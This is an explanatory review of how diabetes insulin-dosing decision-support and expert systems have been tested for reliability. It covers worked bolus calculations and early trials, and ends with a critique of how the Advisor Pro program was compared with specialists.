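# How diabetes decision-support and expert systems are evaluated for reliability, and what the evaluations have found

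## What do diabetes advisory systems do, and what would make one reliable?

Diabetes decision-support systems are computer programs that use a patient's data (glucose readings, meals, past doses) to give advice, which a clinician or the patient may accept, change or reject. Physicians and programmers have built them since the 1980s. An expert system is a decision-support system whose advice comes from rules or models specialists have written from their own knowledge. Most of the advice concerns treatment. *Applications of Clinical Decision Support Systems in Diabetes Care* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 85 studies and found that the software was meant to recommend treatment in 63 of the 81 that stated its purpose. Insulin is the hardest drug to advise on, because the right dose changes from meal to meal and a wrong one can do harm within hours.

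### Why the dose matters in both directions

Insulin is a hormone from the pancreas that lets many of the body's cells take up glucose, the sugar in the blood. In type 1 diabetes the pancreas makes too little insulin, and people need to take it every day to survive. In type 2 diabetes the body stops using insulin properly. Many people with type 2 need only diet, exercise and tablets such as metformin, while others also need insulin. About 830 million people had diabetes in 2022, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Diabetes* (2026). More than 95% of people with diabetes have type 2, and about 9.5 million people had type 1 in 2025.

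Nerve, retina and kidney cells take up glucose without insulin, so high blood glucose enters them unchecked and damages them over years. The best evidence comes from the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial in type 1 diabetes, which the American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024) summarises. The trial used HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months, reported as a percentage. Intensive treatment brought HbA1c to about 7%, compared with about 9% under standard treatment, and cut the rates of onset and progression of eye, kidney and nerve damage by 50 to 76%.

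A severe lack of insulin does harm much sooner. The liver breaks down fat for fuel and releases acids called ketones, which can build up to a life-threatening level. *Diabetic Ketoacidosis*, a patient page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), lists the two most common causes as illness and insulin dosing problems (missed injections, a clogged pump or the wrong dose).

Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, which is glucose below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L). Below 54 mg/dL (3.0 mmol/L) it is clinically serious, because the brain begins to run short of fuel. A severe episode, in which the person needs someone else's help, can lead to seizure, coma or death. ACCORD, a trial that aimed to lower HbA1c towards normal in people with long-standing type 2 diabetes, stopped early, after about three and a half years, because more people were dying under the intensive treatment. Those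 people received large early doses of insulin and had frequent hypoglycaemia, though the American Diabetes Association says the link between hypoglycaemia and the deaths is not straightforward.

Anyone who tests a dosing system therefore has to measure both harms, and HbA1c alone doesn't capture both. An HbA1c of 7% corresponds to an average glucose of about 154 mg/dL, but someone who stays near 154 all day and someone who swings between 50 and 260 can have much the same result. A continuous glucose monitor, a worn sensor that records glucose every few minutes, shows the difference. Its main summary figure is time in range, the share of time glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L). For most adults, the American Diabetes Association recommends more than 70% of the time in range, less than 4% below 70 mg/dL and less than 1% below 54. For older adults, it lowers the time-in-range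 target to 50% and the limit on time below 70 mg/dL to 1%, so doses that produce the same readings could meet the targets for a healthy 40-year-old and miss them for a frail 80-year-old.

### One dose, worked through

Basal insulin, which is either slow-acting or delivered continuously, covers the body's needs between meals and overnight. Clinicians find the right amount by titration, adjusting the dose in steps until glucose reaches its target. *Automated Bolus Calculators*, a review from about 2013, describes a typical scheme in which the night-time dose goes up by 2 or 3 units every four or five days while morning glucose is above 180 mg/dL, then changes in smaller steps until morning glucose settles between 100 and 120 mg/dL.

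A bolus is a dose of fast-acting insulin taken for a meal or to correct high glucose, and its size depends on two personal settings. The carbohydrate ratio is the grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. The correction factor is the fall in glucose that one unit produces. Both vary enormously: the pump in *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* accepts ratios from 1 to 150 g and correction factors from 1 to 400 mg/dL. The calculation also needs insulin on board, the insulin from earlier doses that is still lowering glucose. Without it, people stack one dose on top of another. *AIDCare* (2026), which presents a proof-of-concept diabetes app, puts these together in the usual way:

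dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − insulin on board

Suppose someone who takes 1 unit of insulin per 10 g of carbohydrate is about to eat 60 g. The meal needs 6 units. Their glucose is 220 mg/dL, their target is 120 mg/dL and their correction factor is 50 mg/dL per unit, so the correction adds 2 units. Two hours ago they took 3 units of an insulin that acts for four hours. If its effect fades in a straight line, half is left, so the calculator subtracts 1.5 units and gives a dose of 6.5 units.

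The same settings also predict the final glucose level. Each unit of insulin, whether from an earlier dose or the new one, lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, so 60 grams of carbohydrate that need 6 units must raise it by 6 × 50 = 300 mg/dL. The table repeats this calculation with common mistakes included.

| What goes into the calculator | Meal | Correction | On board | Dose | Predicted glucose afterwards (mg/dL) |
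|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct entries | 6.0 | +2.0 | −1.5 | 6.5 | 120 |
| Earlier dose forgotten | 6.0 | +2.0 | 0 | 8.0 | 45 |
| 90 g entered for a 60 g meal | 9.0 | +2.0 | −1.5 | 9.5 | below zero |
| 30 g entered for a 60 g meal | 3.0 | +2.0 | −1.5 | 3.5 | 270 |
| Glucose entered as 12.2 (mmol/L) where the program expects mg/dL | 6.0 | −2.2 | −1.5 | 2.3 | about 330 |

Glucose can't fall below zero, so the negative value in that row means the person will need roughly 30 g more carbohydrate to escape a severe low. Forgetting 1.5 units of insulin is enough to bring glucose into the clinically serious range, and a wrong setting can do the same. If the duration of insulin action is set to two hours instead of four, the calculator treats the earlier 3 units as used up and again gives 8.0. *An Improved PID Algorithm Based on Insulin-on-Board Estimate for Blood Glucose Control* points out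 this risk.

Most calculators have a maximum dose, which would catch somebody typing 600 g for 60 g (60.5 units) but not a dose of 9.5 units, which is ordinary for many people. The carbohydrate entry is the most likely to be wrong, because people have to estimate it from a plate of food. *A Hybrid CNN–MLLM Architecture for Image-Based Nutrition Estimation* (2026), which describes software that estimates carbohydrate from a photograph, calculates how an error in portion size affects the dose. If a food is a quarter carbohydrate by weight, an 80 g error in the portion is a 20 g error in carbohydrate, which at these settings changes the dose by 2 units, enough to change blood glucose by 100 mg/dL.

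Calculators can also disagree when every entry is right. If there were 3 units of insulin on board instead of 1.5, the *AIDCare* formula would give 6 + 2 − 3 = 5 units. The tubeless pump subtracts insulin on board only from the correction, so if the correction cannot go below zero, it would give the full 6 units for the meal. The better dose depends on whether the earlier insulin is still needed to cover part of an earlier meal, which neither calculation includes. If it is, subtracting it from the new dose leaves glucose high; if not, 6 units lowers glucose to about 70.

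### Kinds of system, and who acts on the advice

A bolus calculator is one of the simplest decision-support systems. Rule-based systems extend this idea with if-then statements taken from specialists or guidelines, such as the titration scheme above. Of the 58 systems whose workings Huang and colleagues could classify, 44 relied on explicit knowledge of this sort. Physiological models are equations for how insulin and glucose move through the body. The software fits them to one patient and searches for the dose that brings predicted glucose to target.

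Case-based systems look for past situations like the present one and reuse what worked. The developers of the 4 Diabetes Support System chose this approach because people on pumps tended to respond to similar meals in a consistent way that differed from person to person. Learned models derive their dosing from data. *Artificial intelligence in glycemic management for diabetes* (2025) describes a program for type 2 diabetes that used reinforcement learning, trying out insulin doses on a model of patients and getting a reward for good glucose levels. Bayesian systems begin with a starting estimate and revise it as a person's own readings come in. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* (Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of one for people with type 1 diabetes who inject insulin several times a day. Language models, the technology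 behind chatbots, produce advice as free text and sometimes leave insulin on board out of a dose. Many newer systems mix these approaches. The photograph software above uses neural networks to estimate the carbohydrate and a fixed formula to calculate the dose, so the unpredictable part is at least limited to one number that the user can check.

Huang and colleagues could identify the software's users in 82 studies. Clinicians used it in 48 and patients in 42, including 8 studies where both did. The difference matters for safety because a hospital doctor can check a strange suggestion against the chart and ask a colleague, while a patient using a phone at a meal usually decides alone, within a minute or two.

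Automated insulin delivery pumps adjust basal insulin themselves from glucose-monitor readings. Nobody accepts or rejects each change, so they fall outside the definition of decision support. They have been available since 2016, according to *Challenges in and opportunities for individualising diabetes technology* (2026), a joint statement of the European and American diabetes associations. *Toward fully algorithmic care for type 1 diabetes* (2026), an opinion article, argues that they should be the default for people with type 1 who can use them safely, and cites a trial in which time in range rose from 61% to 71% over six months. But the joint statement notes that cost keeps the technology from many people with type 1 diabetes, even in rich countries. People who inject insulin still need a way to decide each dose.

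### What "reliable" means here

A reliable system has to calculate correctly, which is the easiest property to establish. For example, given the entries in the first row of the table, the program must return 6.5. Software engineers call this check verification, or "building the system right", a phrase that *The iOSC3 System*, a paper on an expert system for acute heart disease, repeats. They use validation for the separate check of whether the advice is sound, since a program can apply a poor rule correctly. The two treatments of insulin on board are both correct calculations, but at least one of them gives the wrong advice for a given patient at a given lunch.

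The system should also give the same advice for the same data. A fixed formula does, but a language model that generates text partly at random may not, in which case one good answer is weak evidence that the next will be good.

When input is unusual, a system should respond safely, which often means recommending no dose. The reading of 12.2 in the table is an obvious case, because no conscious person about to eat lunch has a glucose of 12 mg/dL. A program that checked its input would stop and ask the user to confirm the reading. *Smartphone apps for calculating insulin dose* (Huckvale, Adomaviciute and colleagues, 2015) examined such apps, and according to the commentary *‘Trust but verify’*, 91% of them did not check the quality of what users typed. Illness, exercise and heat are harder to handle, because they change how insulin acts while every number on the screen still looks normal.

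An advisory system must also benefit patients in use, which ultimately means improving glucose control without more hypoglycaemia. Evaluators often report the acceptance rate, the share of a system's recommendations that users follow, because advice has no effect if nobody follows it. A high rate is a good sign only if the advice is sound, since a busy clinician may also accept bad doses.

### The ladder of tests

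No single test covers all of these properties, so developers and researchers use a range of tests, from cheap ones that put nobody at risk to slow ones that involve many patients.

Software testing checks whether a program does what its designers specified. For a bolus calculator, testers can run thousands of combinations of entries, including absurd ones, and compare each result with the correct calculation. This testing can be nearly complete, but it doesn't show whether the specification was any good.

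In a comparison on past cases, testers run the system on old patient records and score its advice against a reference standard, the judgement or measurement treated as the right answer. This standard may be a specialist's recommendation or a published clinical guideline. When it is a guideline, the score is called guideline concordance, the share of advice that agrees with the guideline. Because no patient took the advice, the score does not measure patient outcomes. Specialists also do not always agree with one another.

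Simulation uses equations in place of a patient to estimate what glucose would do if someone followed the advice. This lets researchers try doses that would be unethical to give to a person, but the results depend on how well the equations represent real patients. In *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026), the virtual patients eat 40 g of carbohydrate at 7:00 and 80 g at noon, and the comparison treatment gets 20 minutes' notice of each meal. Few real people eat on such a regular schedule. Simulation is also a convenient stage for checking whether a system gives consistent results. *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (2026), a plan from outside diabetes, includes repeated runs on the same material at this stage.

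In supervised use, real patients get the advice while a clinician checks it. Evaluators look at whether the system is safe and workable in practice, including whether nurses enter the data correctly and understand the output. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* summarises DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for this early stage that Vasey and colleagues developed with 151 experts, as covering clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. Supervision protects the patients, but it also makes the results harder to interpret, because a good outcome may be due to the clinician who corrected the doses.

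Randomised trials are the first level of evidence that can show whether patients do better because of the system. Chance decides who gets the system and who gets usual care, so other differences between the groups should even out. Many are noninferiority trials, which aim to show that a treatment is not worse than another by more than a margin fixed beforehand. That aim is sensible when the system is meant to save specialists' time. Of the 85 studies that Huang and colleagues reviewed, 36 were randomised controlled trials. But 32 of the 85 had fewer than 100 participants, and of the 75 that gave a follow-up period, 58 lasted less than a year. Studies of that length can detect a change in HbA1c, but they are far too short to measure damage to eyes and kidneys. A trial of 80 people may well have no cases of severe hypoglycaemia, even if one group is safer than the other.

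Data from routine use can show whether a system's benefit lasts after a trial ends and whether rare faults appear among thousands of users. These datasets are larger than those from trials but messier. Studies of hypoglycaemia rates mostly rely on insurance claims for emergency visits and hospital stays. The American Diabetes Association warns that these records miss milder episodes, which are the great majority, and substantially undercount severe ones. A dosing system can therefore look safer in these records than it is, unless researchers also collect glucose-monitor data or ask patients about their episodes.

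## How were the first diabetes expert systems tested?

The first dosing programs automated rules that already existed on paper. In 1981 Jay Skyler and colleagues published instructions telling patients who measured their own glucose when to change their insulin and by how much. Over the next few years several groups put rules of this kind into pocket computers. One of the earliest programs, by Peterson, Jovanovic and Chanoch, advised on both basal insulin and boluses. Seven people with type 1 diabetes used it for six weeks, and their HbA1c fell from 7.8% to 6.2%. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2020 review, reports that HbA1c in a comparison group on standard care fell from 8.4% to 6.9%, a drop only 0.1 percentage points smaller. Most of the improvement probably had little to do with the software, and may have come from teaching, attention or more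 frequent measurement.

### Two pocket computers

Physicians at the Medical University of Lübeck built a wallet-sized device, which they called a learning memory, and published a randomised trial of it in 1991. Before each part of the day, the patient entered a glucose reading, the carbohydrate they planned to eat and a score from 0 to 5 for planned activity. Four to six hours later, they entered another glucose reading. The program adjusted the insulin dose from day to day, changing it more after low readings than after high ones. Once a week, it fitted an equation to the patient's last three weeks of records to estimate how much extra insulin a bigger meal required. It then suggested a range, such as 7 to 9 units, and the patient chose the dose.

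The team first tested the device's rules on more than 10,000 simulated situations. Then 50 people with type 1 diabetes entered a 32-day trial at a diabetes education centre. Everyone got the same teaching. The control group also discussed insulin doses with the staff for 15 minutes a day, while the device group could ask the staff about anything except doses. Over the last two weeks, average glucose was 151 mg/dL (8.4 mmol/L) in the device group and 166 mg/dL (9.2 mmol/L) in the control group. Readings below 59 mg/dL made up 1.7% of the device group's readings and 2.3% of the control group's, a difference that could be due to chance.

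The device did at least as well as daily human advice, but only for a month and in a building with many diabetes educators. The researchers concluded that it could help people at home, which the trial hadn't tested. The analysis also left out four people from the device group, two because of infections and two because they had removed the microchip. The researchers then discarded four controls at random to leave 21 in each group, which mostly wasted data. Leaving out the two who removed the chip is more worrying, because they may be the people the device suited least.

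The Patient-Oriented Insulin Regimen Optimiser (POIRO), from Oxford, was a handheld computer that suggested insulin doses to patients between clinic visits. Patients entered their glucose on a touch-screen and selected the size of the coming meal (nothing, light, normal or large), their expected exercise and their state of health. POIRO used rules and statistics to suggest each dose, within limits set by a doctor. Holman, Smale and colleagues tested it in six people with type 1 diabetes (*Randomized controlled pilot trial of a hand-held patient-oriented, insulin regimen optimizer*, 1996). In this crossover trial, each person spent three weeks with the advice and three weeks without it, in random order. Glucose before meals averaged 135 mg/dL (7.5 mmol/L) with the advice and 160 mg/dL (8.9 mmol/L) without it. Hypoglycaemia was no more frequent or severe with the advice.

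The improvement persisted after the advice was switched off, which Holman and colleagues took as a sign that the device might teach people something. They may well be right, but this complicates a crossover trial, because people who had the advice first would have carried some of the benefit into the comparison period without it.

A second trial gives the best evidence on how far to trust that result. Poerschke's 2004 doctoral thesis, *Development and evaluation of an intelligent handheld insulin dose advisor for patients*, describes rewriting POIRO for a smaller device and testing it in 2001 in eight people, again for three weeks with advice and three without. This time neither average glucose nor HbA1c differed significantly, but people had fewer low readings with the advice (11 against 24) and took less basal insulin. The two trials tested essentially the same method but found different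 benefits. With so few people and so many outcomes, one outcome will often look significant by chance, so neither result deserves much weight.

In the second trial, five of the eight participants took the suggested dose at least 85% of the time. The others took it 54%, 42% and 9% of the time. The 72-year-old man who took it 9% of the time found the program too cautious, and it sometimes recommended odd numbers of units when his insulin pen could deliver only even ones. Another participant had nine low readings in the three weeks with advice and three in the weeks without, but generally injected more than the program suggested, so it is hard to say what the advice contributed.

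The original device had been too big and expensive for wide use. While checking the new software, Poerschke found errors from the original program that the 1996 trial had not exposed. Poerschke calculated that a proper three-group trial of the new version would need 48 people, and in 2004 the team was still looking for funding.

### Systems that modelled the body

Other groups wrote equations for glucose and insulin instead of dosing rules. Testers can check these programs directly by comparing the glucose levels they predict with the patient's meter readings.

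AIDA, an "automated insulin dosage advisor" from London and Budapest, used five settings specific to each patient. Three came from ordinary clinic measurements, and the program estimated the other two, which describe sensitivity to insulin, from glucose readings. Its developers tested this on the records of 30 patients and were able to estimate the settings for 24. They then predicted those patients' glucose for the next five or six days. According to Poerschke, the typical error was 1.93 mmol/L, or about 35 mg/dL. If the program predicted 90 mg/dL, an error of that size would mean a true value of 55, which is on the edge of a clinically serious low, or 125, which needs no action. The developers asked how accurate such predictions must be before a clinic could use them, and they offered AIDA only for teaching. By May 2003, people had downloaded more than 65,000 copies.

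Patients' own readings are a harder test for a model than specialists' expectations. If researchers fitted a simulator to five specialists' predictions about invented cases, a close fit would show that the simulator had captured what the specialists expect. But if all five were wrong about how long an evening dose lasts, the simulator would reproduce the error, and no invented case could reveal it.

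The Diabetes Advisory System (DIAS), developed mainly at Aalborg in Denmark with British partners, was the most thoroughly tested of the model-based systems. It divided the day into 24 one-hour steps and represented each quantity as a probability distribution to allow for inaccurate meters and day-to-day variation in the patient's body. From a few days of meals, doses and readings, it estimated the patient's sensitivity to insulin and how quickly they absorbed their intermediate-acting insulin. It then predicted the effects of different doses, gave each predicted high or low blood glucose a penalty, and recommended the doses with the smallest total penalty.

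In an early test on past records from 12 patients, the system's advice seemed to compare favourably with what clinicians had done. Studies in Denmark and Britain followed, with adults and adolescents, in and out of hospital. Hejlesen (1997), in *DIAS*, concluded that the advice was safe and at least comparable to that of experienced clinicians, "at least in our hands". That qualification is important because the people running the tests had built the system and knew which readings to distrust and which meals to ask about again.

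The team saw the need for a stricter test. Hejlesen, Andreassen and colleagues (1998), in *Using a double blind controlled clinical trial to evaluate the function*, ran a trial in which neither the patients nor the staff treating them knew who was getting the computer's advice, so enthusiasm for the computer couldn't influence the outcome. The researchers argued that many decision-support systems should have to pass such a trial before clinics use them. They concluded that the double-blind design suited DIAS, but this is a finding about the method and doesn't show that patients do better.

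DIAS didn't go straight into routine care. The record of a follow-up project in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes the Danish and British studies as proof of concept. It lists the model as not yet accounting for the body's response after hypoglycaemia, the effect of exercise, or the composition of food. Six people tried DIASnet, a later version for patients to use themselves, in a six-month pilot and had trouble entering the data.

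In *A decision support system for insulin-dose adjustment in insulin-treated subjects*, Tudor (2003) describes another version, for type 2 diabetes. One patient, who took no insulin, ate 100 g of carbohydrate at 10 a.m. The model predicted a glucose level above 144 mg/dL (8 mmol/L) at 2 p.m., but the meter showed 63 mg/dL (3.5 mmol/L). Tudor suspected that dietary fat had an effect on the pancreas that the model left out. For someone on insulin, this error would have supported a larger dose when the person needed less. Tudor also had specialists assess the program's advice without knowing where it came from. It did less well than a diabetologist's advice because the program ignored factors such as age. Tudor nevertheless concluded that the program performed similarly to specialists, which is a generous reading.

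### Doctors as the measure

Each group had devised its own test, so there was no good way of telling whether AIDA was better than DIAS. Roudsari, Leicester and colleagues (1991), in *A Validation Methodology for Testing Decision-Support Systems for Insulin Dosage Adjustment*, a team that included developers of both, proposed a common method. Leicester, Roudsari, Lehmann and Carson set out a longer version in 1994, with five parts:

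- peer review of the cases, since a score means little if other clinicians find the cases unrealistic or incomplete;
- applicability to real settings;
- variation among doctors who advise on the same cases;
- doctors against the computer;
- one algorithm against another.

Requiring applicability would have ruled out some clever systems, such as KADIS, which needed test injections of glucose and insulin to learn a patient's settings. Tudor considered this impractical for anything except research. To interpret the other results, evaluators need to know how much doctors differ from each other. A program that agrees with a specialist on 65% of cases is nearly as good a match as a colleague if two specialists agree on 70%, but a poor match if they agree on 95%.

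The largest comparison of the period tested DIABETES, a rule-based expert system from Thessaloniki, developed with a Manchester hospital. The system recommended and explained changes in insulin dose, based on the type of insulin regimen, the current doses and the glucose at different times of day. *Clinical-evaluation of the DIABETES expert-system for decision-support* (Ambrosiadou, 1996) compared it with the doctors treating 600 insulin-treated patients at five Greek sites, on a scale from 0 for full agreement to 5 for full disagreement. According to Poerschke, 65% of the cases scored 0 or 1.

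The program and the doctor differed by more than this for the other 210 or so patients, and the headline figure doesn't show how many scored 5 or who was right. Tudor attributes most of the disagreement to different ways of managing patients and to the program's division of the day into four parts. The program's rules had to suit everybody, so it raised insulin in small steps and needed several visits to reach a good dose. A doctor who moved faster would have counted as disagreeing, though the slower course may have been safer. Some of the disagreement also came from the program's limitations. For instance, it couldn't work out that a larger evening dose might bring down slightly high glucose during the day.

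A second study did compare the doctors with one another. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see the group's answers and then answer again. Five diabetologists considered 100 cases and made 3,500 comments. Poerschke gives the following agreement figures.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 67.4% | 84.2% |
| Experts with DIABETES | 52.2% | 54.4% |

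In the first round, the program was about 15 points behind a human colleague, which is respectable. After the experts saw each other's reasoning, their answers converged and the gap doubled to about 30 points. Discussion could apparently settle the experts' initial disagreements with each other, but it did little to reduce their disagreements with the program.

The developers turned next to programs that learn from examples. Ambrosiadou, Vadera and colleagues (2000), in *Decision Support Methods in Diabetic Patient Management by Insulin Administration*, trained two of them on 646 cases for which British and Greek experts had chosen one of four insulin regimens. On 100 new cases, a decision tree, which sorts cases through a sequence of simple questions, matched the experts 99 or 100 times, depending on the version. A neural network matched them 58 times. The two scores may not be directly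 comparable, because the breakdown by regimen lists 48 cases of the most common type for the tree and 36 for the network. Either the test cases differed or the two tables count different things. The test measured agreement with the experts' choice of regimen and did not check how the patients fared.

### Rules that need upkeep

Even a system that passes its tests will meet patients unlike any of the test cases. The inputs to the regimen task included two types of diabetes, three levels of glucose at four times of day, and three levels of activity in three parts of the day. Leaving age aside, the full set of inputs allows about 3.4 million combinations, of which the experts had labelled 646. Most combinations will never occur in a real person, but nobody can predict which ones will.

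Asking the experts for more rules doesn't solve this. Paul Compton and R. Jansen argued in 1990 that diabetes expert systems needed planning for long-term use. Their work supports the claim in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* that experts' answers become speculative when the data fall outside their experience. Experts can usually justify a conclusion about a particular patient, but when asked for a general rule, they tend to leave out the conditions they take for granted. The program then applies the rule to cases where the expert would not.

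Compton, Edwards and colleagues (1992), in *Ripple down rules*, proposed building maintenance into the system. When the program gets a real case wrong, an expert gives the right conclusion and identifies the features of the case that justify it. The program stores this as an exception to the rule that failed, so cases the rule already handled correctly keep their answers. The team worked on interpreting laboratory results, where an expert can correct a report before anyone acts on it. A patient alone with a pocket computer may inject a wrong insulin dose before anyone has seen the mistake.

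By the time Poerschke had finished testing the rewritten version of POIRO, new rapid-acting and intermediate-acting insulins had become established, and the program had no rules for them. It needed new algorithms, and so in principle new tests. Tudor thought academic developers generally neglected this work because they were aiming for degrees and publications rather than a finished product. Few systems were in use outside the place that had built them.

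### Why these tests could not establish safety

One problem with small trials is that they follow patients for too little total time to rule out high rates of serious events. No one in the Lübeck trial had severe hypoglycaemia with neurological symptoms, but the 21 device users contributed only 672 days between them. When no events occur in a given period, the data are still consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about three events in that period. Here that would be one severe episode per person about every seven months, an alarming rate for a device meant for lifelong use.

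Software faults can go unnoticed in the same way. If POIRO's six users asked for four doses a day over three weeks, they received about 500 recommendations. A fault that made one dose in a thousand wrong would have had a 60% chance of never appearing. The doctor's limits on each dose would have reduced the effects of some faults, but these limits were wide. Under the original design's suggested limits, a dose could differ from the usual one by half or by 6 units, whichever was greater, so someone who normally took 6 units could be advised to take anything from none to 12. At the correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit used earlier, 6 extra units would lower glucose by 300 mg/dL.

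The participants were also at lower risk than average, because the second POIRO trial admitted only people who could feel their glucose falling and excluded anyone with a serious underlying illness or an HbA1c above 10%. These criteria were the right way to protect volunteers in a first test, but they excluded the people most likely to be harmed by a bad dose.

Testing a system on more patients helps only if there is a comparison group. HumaLink, an American system, gave advice over the telephone, using rules that each patient's own doctor had programmed. In a year, 204 patients made more than 60,000 calls to it. Among active users, HbA1c fell by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points in six months, and crises of high or low glucose became about a third as common. But the study had no control group, and Peterson's trial had already shown how far HbA1c can fall under standard care. The results also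 leave out people who stopped calling, perhaps because the advice had not helped them.

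## How is a system judged against specialists who disagree with one another?

Evaluators using the 1994 validation method were meant to measure how much doctors differ from one another before comparing any of them with a computer. Data on these differences were still scarce more than twenty years later, when Nimri, Dassau and colleagues (2018), in *Adjusting insulin doses in patients with type 1 diabetes*, compared 26 doctors with one another and with a program called Advisor Pro. The program, made by the Israeli company DreaMed Diabetes, uses three weeks of insulin pump and glucose records to recommend new values to the doctor for the pump's basal rate, carbohydrate ratio and correction factor, each of which can vary by time of day.

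### Twenty-six doctors and the same fifteen patients

Each doctor received the same files on 15 people with type 1 diabetes, whose average age was 16 and average HbA1c 8.3%. The files held three weeks of sensor, fingerstick and pump data, the current pump settings, and basic facts such as age and weight. The doctors filled in 390 forms, one per doctor for each patient, with the changes they would make. All but one of the doctors were paediatricians, and they worked at 16 centres in Europe, Israel and Brazil. They did not meet the patients, and nobody changed a pump's settings on their advice.

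To compare the forms, the researchers recorded whether each doctor had given more insulin, given less or left the setting alone for each hour of the day, patient and setting. This gave 24 hours × 15 patients × 3 settings = 1,080 comparison points per pair of doctors. At each point, two doctors could go in the same direction (which includes both leaving the setting alone), go in opposite directions, or split, with one making a change and the other none. The researchers scored the program against each doctor in the same way.

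| Share of comparison points | Basal rate | Carbohydrate ratio | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two doctors: same direction | 41% | 45% | 45.5% |
| Two doctors: opposite directions | 12% | 9.5% | 10% |
| Two doctors: one changed, one did not | 47% | 45.5% | 45% |
| Program and doctor: same direction | 41.5% | 48% | 43.5% |
| Program and doctor: opposite directions | 10% | 3.5% | 8.5% |
| Program and doctor: one changed, one did not | 48.5% | 48.5% | 48% |

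Two doctors agreed on the direction of an insulin change less than half the time. At roughly one point in ten, one doctor wanted more insulin and the other wanted less for the same hour. Agreement was only slightly higher among colleagues, at 48 to 52% of points in the three centres that supplied several doctors. Senior doctors agreed with one another no more often than trainees did, and doctors at centres where most patients used pumps agreed no more often than the rest.

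The scoring probably overstates how much the doctors disagreed. Suppose a patient's glucose is high every afternoon. One doctor might strengthen the lunchtime carbohydrate ratio and another might raise the afternoon basal rate. Both are giving more insulin for the same problem, but the method counts two disagreements. Scoring by the hour also gives a long stretch of the night more weight than a meal. A carbohydrate ratio for 3 a.m. counts as much as one for 8 a.m., though hardly anyone eats at 3 a.m.

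The doctors did agree when the records were clear. One patient's glucose had not come down after several correction boluses, and 92% of the doctors lowered the correction factor, which makes each correction larger. The program recommended the same change.

### How much agreement would luck produce?

Two raters choosing among three options will often agree by chance. Suppose each, without looking at the patient, leaves a setting alone half the time, gives more insulin a quarter of the time and gives less a quarter of the time. Both leave it alone at 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of points, both give more at 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%, and both give less at another 6.25%, for a total of 37.5% agreement. They go in opposite directions at 2 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 12.5% of points, and at the other 50% only one of them changes the setting.

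On basal insulin, the doctors' figures were 41% and 12%, barely distinguishable from those of these raters. They did somewhat better on the other two settings. A common measure of this is Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa would be (41 − 37.5) ÷ (100 − 37.5), or about 0.06, for basal insulin and about 0.13 for the correction factor. Nimri and colleagues report no kappa or other chance-corrected measure.

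The answer depends on the assumed split of half no change, a quarter more insulin and a quarter less. At a given hour, the doctors changed one of the three settings in 28.5% of cases, two in 33.5% and all three in 23%. If they changed nothing in the remaining 15%, they changed about 55% of all comparison points, which is close to the assumed half. The division between increases and decreases matters just as much, and the doctors tended to raise the overall dose. If they made no change 45% of the time, gave more insulin 45% of the time and gave less 10% of the time, chance alone would produce 41.5% agreement and 9% opposition. On those figures, their shared tendency to give more insulin would account for all of their agreement about basal insulin.

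The doctors probably disagreed because many hours in a three-week record give no strong reason to change anything, and doctors handle those hours according to temperament. The case of the patient with the failed corrections shows that their disagreement doesn't mean they were guessing.

### A pass mark taken from the doctors' own spread

Nimri and colleagues tested whether the program disagreed with the doctors more than the doctors disagreed with each other. As in a noninferiority trial, this required a margin, which they took from the doctors' results. They ranked every pair of doctors by agreement and set the minimum at the 25th percentile, the level below which the lowest quarter of pairs fell. For opposite advice, they set the maximum at the 75th percentile. The program passed if its average agreement with the doctors was reliably above the minimum and its average rate of opposite advice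 was reliably below the maximum.

The paper reports the spread between pairs of specialists, from which the pass marks can be estimated. For basal insulin, agreement averaged 41%, with a standard deviation of 9 points. If the pairs followed a bell curve, the pass mark was about 41 − 0.67 × 9, or 35%. The limit for opposite advice was about 17%. Advisor Pro comfortably met both, with 41.5% agreement and 10% opposite advice, and it also passed on the other two settings.

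A pass mark of 35% is lower than the 37.5% that the blindfolded raters reached by chance. The method also makes the test easier to pass when the doctors disagree more. If the spread between pairs of doctors had been twice as wide, the pass mark for basal insulin would have dropped to about 29%.

A program that never recommends any change would probably also have met every mark, though it would have been useless to a group of teenagers with an average HbA1c of 8.3%. It would agree with a doctor whenever the doctor left a setting alone, which by the estimate above is about 45% of the time, and it could never give opposite advice. On basal insulin, it would have agreed with the average doctor slightly more often than another doctor did.

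By the same arithmetic, Advisor Pro changed the setting at about 43% of the comparison points, and on the carbohydrate ratio it went against the doctors at 3.5% of them. (The paper's text gives the 3.5% for the correction factor, but only the table's version adds up to 100%.) A program that made as many changes without regard to the patient would have gone against the doctors two or three times as often. This is the best evidence in the survey that the program and the doctors were responding to the same things in the records.

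Nimri and colleagues report 351 pairs of doctors, but 26 doctors make only 325 pairs. Twenty-seven raters would make 351, so they seem to have included the program's 26 comparisons with the doctors. Removing these would change the averages by at most half a percentage point. A larger problem is that the significance tests treat the pairs as independent, although each doctor appears in 25 pairs and every pair judged the same 15 patients. The pairs therefore provide far less information than the same number of independent comparisons would.

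"As good as the doctors" therefore means only that the program's plan differed from a doctor's plan, on average, no more than a colleague's plan did. This comparison does not measure whose plan was better for the patient.

### Two more surveys, and smaller steps

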